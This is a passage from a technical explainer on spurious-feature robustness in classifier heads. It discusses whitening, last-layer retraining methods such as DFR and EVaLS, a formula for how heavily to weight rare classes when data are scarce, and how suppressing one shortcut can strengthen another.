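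It also doesn't help when the core feature is less reliable. If the core entry's noise were ten times as large, the same derivation would give contributions of 0.17 from the core and 0.74 from the background at 95% agreement, and the head would follow the background.

Whitening also does not fix memorisation. In the earlier example with 100 images and one private entry for each, the ordinary head gave every image a score of exactly 1. With that many entries, whitening produces the same head. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address the other causes that Nagarajan and colleagues identified.

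The experiments used a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds and CelebA and a BERT network fine-tuned on MultiNLI. New heads were then fitted to the biased training data, with the penalty chosen by class-balanced accuracy, so no step used group labels. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also raised it significantly on CelebA. Scaling each entry separately, which leaves the correlations between entries in place, did about ten points worse on Waterbirds than no scaling. Whitening also improved AFR on Waterbirds but made no significant difference to it on CelebA or MultiNLI.

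On MultiNLI, the whitened head relied less on high-variance directions, as intended, but the gain in worst-group accuracy was small and not significant. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need them to judge how two sentences are related.

Whitening can do harm when the core feature is the high-variance one, because the ordinary head already favours that feature and equalizing the variances removes its advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar trade-off between optimizers, where SGD's bias toward strong features helped it when the spurious pixel was faint. A developer who doesn't know which feature has the higher variance can't predict whether whitening will help.

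### How heavily to weight rare examples

Even with the right labels, someone has to choose how much weight to give the rare examples. The usual weight is the ratio of the class sizes, so a class that makes up a fifth of the data gets a weight of 4. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that this weight is too low when the head has few examples to learn from.

Their model has two classes with Gaussian feature vectors and a linear head fitted by squared error. Let π be the share of the rare class and δ the number of entries in the vector divided by the number of examples. The weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

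(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual ratio, and the second is a correction that grows as data become scarce. For π = 0.2 the formula gives:

| Entries per example (δ) | Weight of a rare example |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 13 |
| 0.4 or more | no finite weight is enough |

If increasing the weight always lowers the rare class's error and raises the common class's error, this weight also minimises the error of the worse class. Beyond the limit of δ = 2π, the rare class has the higher error at any weight.

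DFR balances its groups by discarding examples, but in the model, weighting them gives lower error. With π = 0.2, δ = 0.2 and class averages 4 standard deviations apart, the best weight gives an error of 5.5% in both classes. Cutting the common class down to the size of the rare one gives 9.1%, because fewer examples remain for the same number of entries. On CelebA, however, Hill and colleagues found that DFR did better with discarding than with weighting. This may be because they used the logistic loss, where example weights gradually lose their effect during long training if the head can separate the data perfectly.

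Most of a network's entries hardly matter, so to apply the formula to real networks, Stromberg and colleagues counted only the directions needed to cover 99% of the variance. There were three for a CelebA task in which 21% of people have straight hair. With 20 held-out images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight clearly improved accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 images, the two weights are almost the same.

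The result concerns rare classes, and the experiments did not include spurious features. The same weighting could be applied to groups, but the number of directions might then be misleading, because a core feature with low variance could fall outside the directions that explain 99% of the variance.

### Several shortcuts at once

Group labels help only with the spurious features that someone thought to label. Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen another, a problem Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Ghaznavi and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that DFR and group DRO don't protect a network against unlabeled shortcuts.

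A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a vector has an entry of ±1 for the core feature, ±2 for the background and ±2 for a nearby object, and all three agree on every training image. The max-margin head has weights (0.11, 0.22, 0.22). Now someone balances the backgrounds but not the objects. The new max-margin head is (0.2, 0, 0.4), and the scores for an image in the positive class change as follows:

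| Image | Before balancing | After balancing the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong background | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Wrong object | 0.11 | −0.60, wrong |
| Wrong background and object | −0.78, wrong | −0.60, wrong |

Before the repair, the background evidence was just strong enough to outweigh object evidence that favored the wrong class. Without the background evidence, the head relies more on the object and misclassifies images it used to classify correctly.

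Ghaznavi and colleagues tested a case like this with a new set of images. The top half of each image is a photograph, which determines the label, and the bottom half is a digit or a piece of clothing, in red or green. They treated the type of object in the bottom half as a known shortcut and its colour as an unknown one. The object type matched the label 75% of the time. On the groups defined by both shortcuts, DFR did much worse with labels for object type alone than with labels for both. EVaLS-GL did better than DFR with the partial labels, and EVaLS, which used no group labels, did better still. The advantage over DFR grew as the link between colour and label strengthened.

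Incomplete labels can therefore be worse than none, at least when the first network's mistakes reflect both shortcuts. EVaLS selects high-loss images, which may have the wrong colour, the wrong style or both.

Labelling every shortcut would avoid the problem, but the number of groups doubles with each shortcut. Two classes and two yes-or-no shortcuts make 8 groups, and five shortcuts make 64. The smallest groups also become very small, which limits DFR because it cuts every group to the size of the smallest. If two shortcuts each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other, only 5 examples in 2,000 conflict with both.
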